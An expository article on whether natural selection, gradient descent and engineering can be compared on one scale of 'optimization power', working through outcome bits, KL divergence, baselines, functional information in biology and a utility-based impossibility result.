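# Comparing the optimization power of evolution, gradient descent and engineering

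## What a common scale for optimizers would have to do

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high by some goal. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the phrase to natural selection, gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks) and human engineering. All three produce things that would almost never arise by chance, such as an eye, a translation program or a suspension bridge. Several authors have therefore proposed putting them on one scale, partly in the hope of forecasting what AI systems will be able to do and how soon.

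In this literature, an optimizer is any process, with or without a mind, that reliably moves a system toward outcomes that rank higher on some objective. The objective is the ranking or score that makes one outcome better than another. The optimizer's search space is the set of designs or outcomes it could in principle reach.

### Three optimizers

Natural selection works on populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 statement that the process requires individuals to differ, different types to survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring to resemble their parents in how well they do so. In Darwin's example, longer-legged wolves catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged pups. The gene pool stores the resulting changes, but most of what an individual animal learns is lost. *Optimization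 and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a cat, whose brain learns throughout its life but whose learning doesn't accumulate after it dies.

Gradient descent adjusts numbers to reduce an error. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of a program that finds the square root of two. The program defines the error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is right, and starts with x = 1. The slope of the error there is −4, so a slightly larger x would lower the error. With a step size of 0.001, the program moves x to 1.004, computes the slope again, and repeats until x settles near 1.41421. Training a neural network uses the same loop with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) and an error (the loss) that scores the network's answers on examples. The computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect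 to every parameter, then adjusts them all at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlike a wolf population, which contains rival candidates, gradient descent varies a single set of parameters. The slope plays the role of selection, and in the simplest version of the method, each step passes only the current parameter values to the next.

Engineering is harder to describe. *Engineering Design Optimization* (Martins and Ning, 2022) describes a loop in which engineers settle the requirements, start from a past design or a new idea, analyse it with a numerical model or build and test it, and decide whether it is good enough. If it isn't, they change it using intuition, experience or a comparison of alternatives. So the design varies, people select using evidence from models and tests, and they draw on a very large memory that includes drawings, textbooks, standards and every earlier product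 that someone can take apart. Engineers can also change the objective partway through. A team that sets out to minimize a vehicle's weight may find that the lightest design costs too much to make, and decide to minimize manufacturing cost instead.

Evolution, gradient descent and engineering overlap. Engineers delegate parts of their design process to gradient methods, simulated evolution and, lately, AI agents. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), for example, gives agents 47 engineering tasks in which they improve a working design under constraints. Evolution also produced the brains that do the engineering. Anyone scoring engineering therefore has to decide where it begins. A reader raised this problem in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008), and Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as its builders.

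### Four quantities under one name

"Optimization power" can mean how good the result is, how much effort went in, how fast improvement comes, or how widely the method works. Even a single author can use it in different senses. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky means the quality of the result, measured by how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he describes the history of life as "optimization power in, and optimized products out", which makes power an input.

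The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treats optimization power as an input. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to his book on machine intelligence, says that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power here is the effort people or machines apply, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the phrase in two senses within one model, both for something a training process uses up and for what a learned algorithm can do. The training process has a total amount P of optimization power. It uses f(x) of that to find a learned algorithm that can itself perform x bits of optimization on each new problem, and the remaining P − f(x) to tune the algorithm's behaviour directly.

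A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* pointed out that if you rank methods without counting evaluations (tests of one candidate against the objective), time or resources, exhaustive search usually comes first, because it tries every option and so cannot miss the best one. The essay had already addressed this by dividing the result by the resources used. On that basis, it calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though human engineers could not yet build a butterfly.

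Speed also differs from effort, since ten thousand tests run in parallel take about as much work as ten thousand run in sequence but finish far sooner. An optimizer can also do one job well without having breadth. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. Definitions of intelligence differ in similar ways. Among the definitions that Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* collects from AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's is based on achieving goals in a wide range of environments, Ray Kurzweil's on making the best use of limited resources, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's on rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space.

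### Bits and KL divergence

Most proposals for a common scale use bits, where each bit is a halving of probability. A one-in-two chance is worth 1 bit, one in four is worth 2, one in eight is worth 3, and about one in a million is worth 20. In general, the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. Getting the second best is worth 2 bits, because the chance of doing at least that well is two in eight.

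Logarithms keep very small probabilities manageable and make the scores of independent results additive. If one result had a chance of 1/8 (3 bits) and an independent one had a chance of 1/4 (2 bits), the chance of both was 1/32 (5 bits).

The probabilities usually come from a baseline, which is the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the optimizer. Outcome bits are then minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

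Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions. For each outcome, take the base-2 logarithm of its new probability p divided by its old probability q, then average those logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

If bending a fair coin makes it land heads 75% of the time, the bent coin's divergence from the fair one is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19 bits. A coin that always lands heads scores 1 bit, and an unaltered coin scores 0. Swapping the two coins in the formula gives about 0.21 bits, so the order of comparison matters.

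The two measures can give different values for the same process because KL divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, but not whether they moved toward better outcomes. Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline. A process that always produces the second best has a KL divergence of 3 bits from the baseline but only 2 outcome bits. One that always produces the worst also has a divergence of 3 bits, but it has 0 outcome bits.

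### What "twice as powerful" requires

Calling one optimizer more powerful than another requires only an ordinal scale, but calling it twice as powerful requires a ratio scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Second place in a race is behind first, whether by a second or an hour. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length has both, so a 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope, even when both are measured in feet. Celsius has equal steps but no true zero, so a 20 °C day is not twice as hot as a 10 °C day, and the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 68 °F and 50 °F.

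If an objective only ranks outcomes, it may not even show which of two optimizers is more powerful. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares two agents. One gets the best outcome half the time and the third best the other half. The other gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better on average. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0 points, the first agent averages 9 and the second 8.91. If the third outcome is worth 2 points instead of 8, the ranking stays the same, but the first agent's average falls to 6, below the second's.

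Economists put numbers on outcomes with a utility function, which represents preferences between gambles. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that such a function is as arbitrary as a temperature scale, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. A measure of optimization that changes when utilities are rescaled in this way partly reflects the choice of scale.

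Bits look better in this respect because they have a zero and can be added. But while a 20-bit result is about a thousand times less likely by chance than a 10-bit one, it isn't necessarily twice as useful or twice as hard to get.

### A panel of 100 switches

A toy problem helps distinguish these ideas. A panel has 100 switches, each with two positions, one of which is correct. The optimizer does not know which positions are correct, and its score is the number of switches set correctly. The search space contains 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and exactly one of them scores 100. In each evaluation, the optimizer sets the whole panel and reads the score.

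All three optimizers can attempt, in some form, to find switch settings that score well. Simulated natural selection would keep a population of settings, copy high scorers more often than low scorers, and occasionally flip a switch in the copies. Gradient descent has no slope to follow when a switch can only be up or down, so somebody would first have to replace each switch with a smoothly turning dial and define scores for the positions in between. An engineer might open the device and inspect its wiring.

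On the panel, the quality of the result is the final score. Effort is the number of evaluations, or the hours or electricity used. Speed is points gained per minute. Measuring breadth requires another panel, perhaps one where switch 7 helps only if switch 12 is up.

### Four tests for a scale

A common scale first needs one definition that means the same thing for all three optimizers. The mathematics is encouraging for two of them, evolution and gradient descent. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) points to an equation from quantitative genetics that describes evolution as gradient ascent. In it, the change in a population's average traits equals its heritable variation multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. Grimmer also describes a more general law, due to Frank (2025), that covers natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating: Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The change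 in the system, Δθ, is a force f, scaled by a metric M that sets how readily the system moves in each direction, plus a bias b and noise ξ. Grimmer objects that the law classifies methods but does not identify which evolutionary mechanism would carry one out.

Optimizers that share a form can also differ in how many steps they need to make the same progress. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with 90 weights both by gradient descent and by random mutation. Averaged over runs, the mutated networks followed the same path as gradient descent, and the match generally improved as the mutations got smaller. But at the mutation size used for this comparison, ten rounds of mutation made as much progress as one gradient step.

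Some cases of selection are also hard to place on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations in which each of two types spreads when it is the rarer one. When the two are equally common, the pressures cancel and the mix stays constant. A scale that counts change would give such a population a score of zero, even though selection is holding it there. Grimmer's list also leaves out engineering. Flint's definition does cover a building crew that replaces a wall taken down overnight, because it requires only that a system head for a small set of target states and recover from disturbance. However, the definition identifies optimizers without yet ranking them by power.

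The ranking should also survive reasonable changes of baseline, encoding and units. *Engineering Design Optimization* observes that a designer can describe a square by its side or by its area. Suppose the goal is a big square with a side of at most 10 metres, and someone achieves 9. If the baseline is a randomly chosen side, the chance of doing at least as well is 10%, or 3.3 bits. If it is a randomly chosen area, the chance is 19%, or 2.4 bits. Such shifts are tolerable as long as the order holds, but it is a problem if one sensible encoding ranks natural selection above a design team and another, equally sensible, reverses them.

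People must also be able to estimate an optimizer's score on the scale. Yudkowsky's standard example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and nobody can count the arrangements of those atoms that would make an equally good car. *Measuring Optimization Power* acknowledges that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Rough estimates would be enough to rank two optimizers, provided the errors are smaller than the difference between their scores.

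Finally, the number should let us predict how an optimizer will perform on a new problem. A commenter on the same essay imagined an optimizer seeking the highest point in two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. A random choice is equally unlikely to land on the highest point of either, so reaching it earns the same number of bits in both. Yet a method that only walks uphill will reach the top of the single hill and will probably get stuck on a lower peak in the other landscape. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which the measure was never meant to capture, and that one kind of search may bog down where another succeeds at once. The reply is consistent, but it means that a forecaster can't use a high score on the single hill to predict performance on the many-hilled landscape.

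## Counting bits: how unlikely the result would be by chance

To calculate outcome bits by the recipe in *Measuring Optimization Power*, first rank the outcomes from best to worst. Next, add up the baseline probabilities of the outcome achieved and of every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

outcome bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

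When all outcomes are equally likely, as in the earlier example with eight outcomes, the formula reduces to log₂(N/M), where N is the number of outcomes and M is the number that are at least as good as the result.

The simplest baseline for the panel of 100 switches is to set each switch by tossing a coin. All 2¹⁰⁰ settings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) are then equally likely, and a typical score is about 50. About 1.9 × 10¹³ of these settings have at most ten switches wrong and so score at least 90, which means a score of 90 corresponds to 55.9 bits.

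| Switches right | Chance of doing at least as well | Outcome bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 1 in 35 | 5.1 |
| 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 21.8 |
| 90 | 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 55.9 |
| 99 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 93.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

Bits rise faster as the score gets higher. A score of 75 is halfway between a typical chance result and a perfect score, but it gives only 21.8 of the 100 possible bits. Going from 50 correct switches to 51 adds less than a quarter of a bit, while going from 99 to 100 adds 6.7, because 101 settings score at least 99 and only one scores 100.

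The sum has to include the better outcomes as well as the one achieved. Each setting of the panel, good or bad, has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of coming up. If we counted only that chance, a setting with 50 switches right would score 100 bits, the same as a perfect one.

Yudkowsky also holds that the less likely a result is without an optimizer, the stronger the evidence that one produced it. A commenter on the essay objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. If we know in advance that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024. The objection is right, because bits measure only how unlikely a result is by chance, and inferring its cause also requires knowing what the possible optimizers tend to produce.

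### The same formula in biology

Molecular biologists reached this formula from a different question, namely how much information a molecule needs to do its job. Jack Szostak introduced the term "functional information" in 2003, and Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, extended the idea beyond molecules. They pick a function, such as binding a certain chemical, and a level of performance E. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well, the functional information is:

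I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

This is the outcome-bits formula with all configurations equally likely. The value is zero for the worst possible performance, since every configuration does at least that well. It reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when only one of N configurations is good enough. If no configuration can perform the function, the value is undefined.

One example from Hazen and colleagues is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire department to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that roughly 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) possible strings would work, including FIREONMAIN, MAPLENMAIN and some misspellings, which gives a score of about 37 bits. The score is not very sensitive to the guess, since doubling it to 2,000 lowers the score by only one bit.

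Hazen and colleagues also sampled programs from Avida, a software world of small programs that can copy themselves and mutate. In one experiment, they generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions each and counted how many times each program carried out a particular logic operation. Bits rose fairly smoothly with performance up to 48 operations, then jumped, and jumped again after 58. They suggest that several unrelated kinds of program can do the task, each with its own maximum performance. Once the required performance exceeds one of these maximums, no program of that kind qualifies, so the bits jump. The switch panel has no such jumps because its score is a sum over independent switches. In a system like Avida, the bits needed for a modest performance are a poor guide to the bits needed for a slightly better one.

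In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) apply the formula to whole organisms. Let Ω be the number of possible types of organism, and Q the number of types at least as fit as the one observed, counting that type itself. The organism's adaptedness is log₂(Ω/Q). If one type in a thousand is at least as fit, its adaptedness is about 10 bits. They note that this is a special case of Szostak's measure, and they prefer it to the more common method of counting the DNA sites that selection preserves.

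Their main result uses coding theory to reach nearly the same number. Suppose a biologist wants to label types of organism with strings of binary digits, which are, from shortest to longest, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Without a theory of which organisms to expect, the biologist might as well assign the labels at random. The theory of natural selection implies that fitter types are more likely to turn up, so they should get the shorter labels. For any organism observed, the "reproductive information" is the average length of its label under random assignment minus the average length under assignment by fitness. Peck and Waxman prove that this always differs from log₂(Ω/Q) by less than 4 bits.

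With 14 types of unequal fitness, for example, the labels average 2.4 digits. The fittest type gets a one-digit label, which is 1.4 digits shorter than average, while log₂ 14 is 3.8. The difference between 1.4 and 3.8 bits is large here, but a difference of that size would hardly matter for a real organism, which Peck and Waxman expect to carry thousands of bits or more.

The theorem shows that outcome bits also measure how much knowing what an optimizer favours shortens a description of what it produces. Yudkowsky had suggested a related test in 2008, that something is worth treating as an optimizer only if stating its goal and its power shortens the total description of events. But the theorem doesn't make outcome bits easier to calculate. Both of Peck and Waxman's quantities require knowing how the possible types rank by fitness, and varying 10 sites in a genome already produces more than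 a million genotypes to rank.

### A measured case: proteins that bind ATP

For some simple functions, a large random sample can replace the full ranking. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched for proteins that bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They made a library of 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids. They joined each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so that they could copy and read the RNA of any protein that bound ATP.

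*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) describes how Keefe and Szostak passed the library over a column carrying ATP, copied the molecules that stuck, and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the library bound to the column. The search yielded four new ATP-binding proteins that appeared unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein.

In *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Szostak puts the frequency of such proteins at about one in 10¹¹, or about 36.5 bits. At that frequency, the library would have begun with about 60 binders, most of which were lost along the way. If the four survivors had been the only binders, the frequency would have been one in 1.5 × 10¹², or 40.4 bits, so a fifteenfold difference in frequency changes the score by only about 4 bits.

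There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, so singling out one would take 346 bits. Binding ATP scores only 36.5 bits because, if the estimate is right, about 10⁹³ of those chains can do it.

The score of 36.5 bits may still be too low. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help hold the ATP, so proteins that can bind it unaided may be rarer than one in 10¹¹. The score also covers only the level of binding that the early rounds required. Keefe and Szostak went on to mutate the survivors and select again. The best protein they examined bound ATP at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound other nucleotides, the family of molecules that includes ATP. Binding was between two and 600 times weaker when parts of the ATP molecule were missing. Proteins that good are presumably much rarer in a random library,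 but the frequency estimate doesn't cover them.

Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues measured how the score grows with performance for RNA in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (2004). They compared eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a chemical relative of ATP, and determined how much information it takes to specify each one's structure. Binding ten times more tightly required about 10 more bits. That is equivalent to fixing five more positions in the sequence, at 2 bits each, and it makes a suitable molecule about 1,000 times rarer. They saw a similar relationship in two RNAs that catalyse a reaction, but that is too little evidence to assume it holds for other molecules, let alone for cars or software.

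*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that certain catalytic RNAs occur about once in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, which is 40 to 43 bits. This is close to the protein figure, partly because an experiment that starts with 10¹⁵ random sequences is unlikely to find anything much rarer than one in 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits. An eye or a jet engine is almost certainly far too rare to find in any random sample.

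For such objects, the bit count is an ideal that nobody can fully calculate. Hazen and colleagues say a rigorous calculation requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. Yudkowsky compares the measure to Bayesian updating over all possible hypotheses, which nobody can fully carry out either. He calls his measure a "gold standard" for judging more practical methods, and Peck and Waxman use the same term for theirs.

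### Trials, time and difficulty

Keefe and Szostak had to test trillions of proteins to find their ATP binders. A chemist who designed an equally good one at the first attempt would also score 36.5 bits, because the formula depends only on the result. The best of n random tries tends to score about log₂ n bits, so random search can also score highly if it runs long enough. For example, someone who sets the switch panel at random once a second and keeps the best setting will probably reach 75 switches within six weeks, which scores 21.8 bits.

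A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and how many of them must run one after another. The commenter also thought the score depended mostly on the size of the problem. The panel example partly supports this, because with 200 switches instead of 100, a perfect setting scores 200 bits, even if the optimizer has the answers written down.

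In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the formula already accounts for time and resources indirectly, because only achieved outcomes count towards the score. A machine that will be smashed in a year scores zero if it spends that year on an exhaustive search it cannot finish. A critic replied that the same search would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. The defender accepted that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and available power, and not to an algorithm alone. This makes the definition consistent, but anyone comparing the bits of natural selection with those of a design team must then decide what time and resources each had, or divide the bits by the amount used.

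One participant also worried that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's and only slightly better. Another answered that this would be a fact about the problem. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of those, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. The answer is sound, but it means that a large number of bits doesn't by itself imply a large benefit or danger.

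Two problems can also earn the same number of bits when one is much harder to solve. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* compared finding a number that gives a certain total when added to another number with finding a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. If both puzzles are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, their correct answers earn the same number of bits. Yet the first is simple subtraction, while the participant noted that there was no known efficient method for solving the second in general. By this measure, a pocket calculator solving the first puzzle would score the same as a machine that could solve any puzzle of the second kind.

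In the essay, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a bit count. "Efficient" refers to the resources used to get a result, and "cross-domain" requires good results on many kinds of problem. The essay gives no formula for either. One commenter asked what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was not simply a number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

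It also distinguishes bits from impressiveness, using the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue had to find good moves afresh in every game, so each win can be counted as additional bits. People who know how the program works tend to be impressed only once, and they treat all its wins together as no greater an achievement than writing the program. Anyone scoring gradient descent similarly has to choose whether to count only the bits in the network it found or also those in every answer the network later gives.

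## Choosing the baseline and the goal

A perfect setting of the switch panel scores 100 bits only if the baseline is a coin toss for every switch. If each switch is instead already right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a perfect setting scores 15.2 bits. A setting with 90 switches right drops from 55.9 bits to 0.8, because 90 is now the average for an untouched panel.

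A change of baseline can also reverse a ranking. Suppose optimizer A correctly sets all 60 switches on a panel where each is right half the time by default, and optimizer B correctly sets all 80 on a panel where each is right 90% of the time by default.

| Optimizer | Switches set | Bits if every switch is a coin toss | Bits from the true defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 12.2 |

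Someone who sees only the finished panels and counts the possible settings will rank B first by 20 bits, while someone who knows how the panels behave when left alone will rank A first by almost 48 bits. Both use the formula correctly, so the size of the search space alone doesn't settle which optimizer did more.

### Candidate baselines

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. If we knew nothing about the rocket, we could treat every position in a region of space containing both planets as equally likely. If we knew how much energy its fuel would release, we could consider only outcomes that release that much. If we also knew the launch site, we could narrow these to orbits that pass through it. Each piece of knowledge makes the arrival on Earth less surprising, so the same flight counts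 as fewer bits of optimization. Altair concludes that the choice of baseline isn't always objective, because it depends on what we want to measure against.

For natural selection, the baseline with the fewest assumptions is random DNA, and a wolf's genome would score extremely high against it. A stricter baseline is the same population reproducing and mutating without selection, which population geneticists call neutral evolution. Wolves would still give birth to wolves for many generations if survival were pure luck, so the bits measured against this baseline reflect only what selection has changed or preserved since the starting date.

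For gradient descent, the baseline could be a network with each weight drawn at random from all the numbers a computer can store, or an untrained network as training programs create it. Engineers choose the structure of an untrained network and the range of its starting weights so that training will go well. If we use completely random weights as the baseline, we also credit gradient descent with those choices. If training starts from an already trained network, that network is the fair baseline for the new training.

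For engineering, the baseline can be anything from a random assembly of atoms to the best existing design. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that people usually judge a solution against what is obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress, since a program can do far better than random noise and still fall short of what a person finds obvious. A car that beats 99% of existing cars scores 6.6 bits against them, but its score against randomly arranged atoms would be too large to estimate.

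*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes one way to keep baselines consistent, which is to choose a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and measure how much better or worse other agents do in the same environment. But natural selection and engineers seldom work in the same environment. If we score a bird's wing against random DNA and an aircraft's wing against last year's model, the bird's wing will score far higher, mostly because the baselines differ.

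### What to count

To treat all possibilities as equally likely, we have to decide what counts as one possibility. In biology, we could count genotypes (genetic sequences) or phenotypes (the traits they produce). For an RNA molecule, one important phenotype is the shape it folds into, and many sequences fold into the same shape.

Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, used software to predict the shapes of a million random RNA sequences of 126 letters and of natural sequences of the same length from a database. They estimate that about 10¹² broad types of shape are possible. The natural sequences had only 68 of them, all of which also appeared among the random sequences.

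Suppose the goal is to produce one particular natural shape. The chance is one in 10¹² (40 bits) if all shapes are equally likely, but roughly one in a million or better (about 20 bits or fewer) if all sequences are equally likely. The number of bits also depends on how finely we distinguish shapes. For RNAs of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues needed about 10⁴ random sequences to find all the natural shapes at the coarsest of five levels of detail, but about 10⁷ at the finest, a difference of 10 bits.

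What we count also affects how much credit we give selection. Dingle and colleagues found that, at every length they studied, shapes that were common in random sequences were also common in nature, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. They infer that evolution mostly used shapes that mutation readily produces, and that selection then refined the sequences. They propose random sequences as the baseline for detecting selection. If we count shapes instead, we credit selection with finding shapes that were easy to find.

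In a neural network, the weights correspond to the genotype and the function they compute corresponds to the phenotype. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all functions are equally likely, finding a particular one scores 128 bits. But with randomly chosen weights, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. In networks with unusually large starting weights, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than average, which reduces the score for finding one of them to about 45 bits.

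Smaller starting weights made the preference for simple functions even stronger, so the baseline depended on a setting chosen before training. But in networks that used a different activation function, ReLU, the size of the starting weights made little difference.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. Networks with small starting weights did much better when the target function was simple. Much of their success therefore came from a bias toward simple functions that was present before training. That bias counts toward gradient descent's optimization power if the baseline treats all functions as equally likely, but not if the baseline is an untrained network.

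Continuous quantities raise the same problem, as the earlier example of a square's side and area showed. Suppose an engineer needs a step size for gradient descent between 0.0001 and 1, and smaller is better. A step size of 0.001 or less scores about 10 bits if all values in the range are equally likely, but only 2 bits if each factor of ten is equally likely, because the range covers four factors of ten and the target covers one.

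These differences arise when people derive the baseline from the encoding. Altair notes that once the probabilities are fixed, stretching the scale doesn't change the number of bits, as long as the outcomes stay in the same order.

### Goals chosen after the fact

Choosing the goal after seeing the result can make anything look like an optimizer. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a one in 2³⁰ chance, so someone who picks the observed sequence as the goal can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but then pointed out that this would tend to assign everyone the goal of obeying the laws of physics, which everyone achieves perfectly.

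Using what would have happened anyway as the baseline solves the physics case, because the laws would have held regardless, so obeying them scores zero. For the coin, we can use the test from *Measuring Optimization Power* that stating a goal must shorten the total description of events. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, which cancels the coin's 30-bit score. Specifying "all heads" takes far fewer bits, so a run of 30 heads would keep most of its score.

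### Rankings and utilities

Outcome bits use only the order of outcomes, so getting the second best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that it should count for more in the first case.

Averaging bits can produce odd results when chance is involved. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 points are equally likely under the baseline. A cautious optimizer always gets 3 points, which scores 0.58 bits. A gambler gets 4 points half the time and 0 the other half, which scores an average of 0.79 bits. The gambler scores more bits but averages only 2 points, against 3 for the cautious optimizer. Averaging treats bits as rewards, so the measure no longer depends only on how the outcomes are ranked.

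Measures that use utilities have had trouble with units. One candidate, based on an early suggestion by Altair, divides the gain in expected utility (the average weighted by probability) by the expected utility under the baseline. On the switch panel, going from 50 points to 90 is an 80% gain. Adding 1,000 points to every score leaves all preferences the same but reduces the gain to about 4%.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility with the worst outcome set to zero. The score is the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, converted to bits. In the three-outcome example, achieving 4 points would score 0.81 bits. But adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 points would raise the score to 1.58 bits, even though that outcome has no chance of happening.

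John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) links utility to bits through the kind of code that Peck and Waxman use, with shorter labels for likelier possibilities. Wentworth constructs a probability model in which states of the world with higher utility are likelier:

P(x) is proportional to 2^(αu(x))

Here u(x) is the utility of state x and α is any positive number. The ideal label for x has −log₂ P(x) bits, which equals a constant minus αu(x). Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average label length. If someone wants a house, worlds with a house have shorter labels than worlds with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the world's label.

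The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't fix a scale, because α can be any positive number and, as Wentworth notes, each α gives a different model. If a house is worth 2 units of utility more than a pile of lumber, building it saves 2 bits when α is 1 and 20 bits when α is 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the bits saved are just utility in another form and don't provide a useful measure of optimization power.

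### Six requirements and an impossibility result

Three months after *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel listed six formal requirements for a measure based on utilities:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
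4. An action scores zero if its expected utility is the same as the baseline's.
5. An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Choosing at random between two actions gives the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that it should reveal something that expected utility doesn't. They proved that the six requirements leave little room for this. Requirement 6 means that each outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average of these, weighted by probability. By requirement 5, the outcome scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that the outcome scores are then just the utilities with a different unit and zero point. Requirement 4 fixes the zero point, which leaves:

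score = k × (expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline)

The positive number k sets the unit, so it has to change when someone rescales the utilities. On the switch panel, we could divide the gain in average score by the difference between a perfect score and zero, so raising the average from 50 to 90 would score 0.4. Going from 50 correct switches to 51 would add as much as going from 99 to 100, whereas the last switch adds far more in outcome bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard the result as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure this way, though they don't rule out an illuminating choice of k.

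Outcome bits satisfy requirements 2, 3 and 6 but not the others. They violate requirement 5, as the gambler's score shows. They violate requirement 4 because the baseline averages 0.72 bits in the three-outcome example. They violate requirement 1 because when a slightly worse outcome improves enough to tie with the one achieved, its whole probability suddenly enters the sum.

One reader questioned requirements 4 and 5. If someone wants money, a menial job may pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery does not obviously take less optimization power. Someone replied that we may want to credit only useful optimization. A measure that satisfies requirement 5 has to follow benefit, which is different from difficulty.

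Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up requirement 6 and satisfies the other five. It uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world. The score is the smallest KL divergence between the baseline and any probability distribution with at least as high an expected utility as the optimizer achieved. An optimizer that changes a lot for a small benefit therefore gets credit only for the smallest change that would have done as well.

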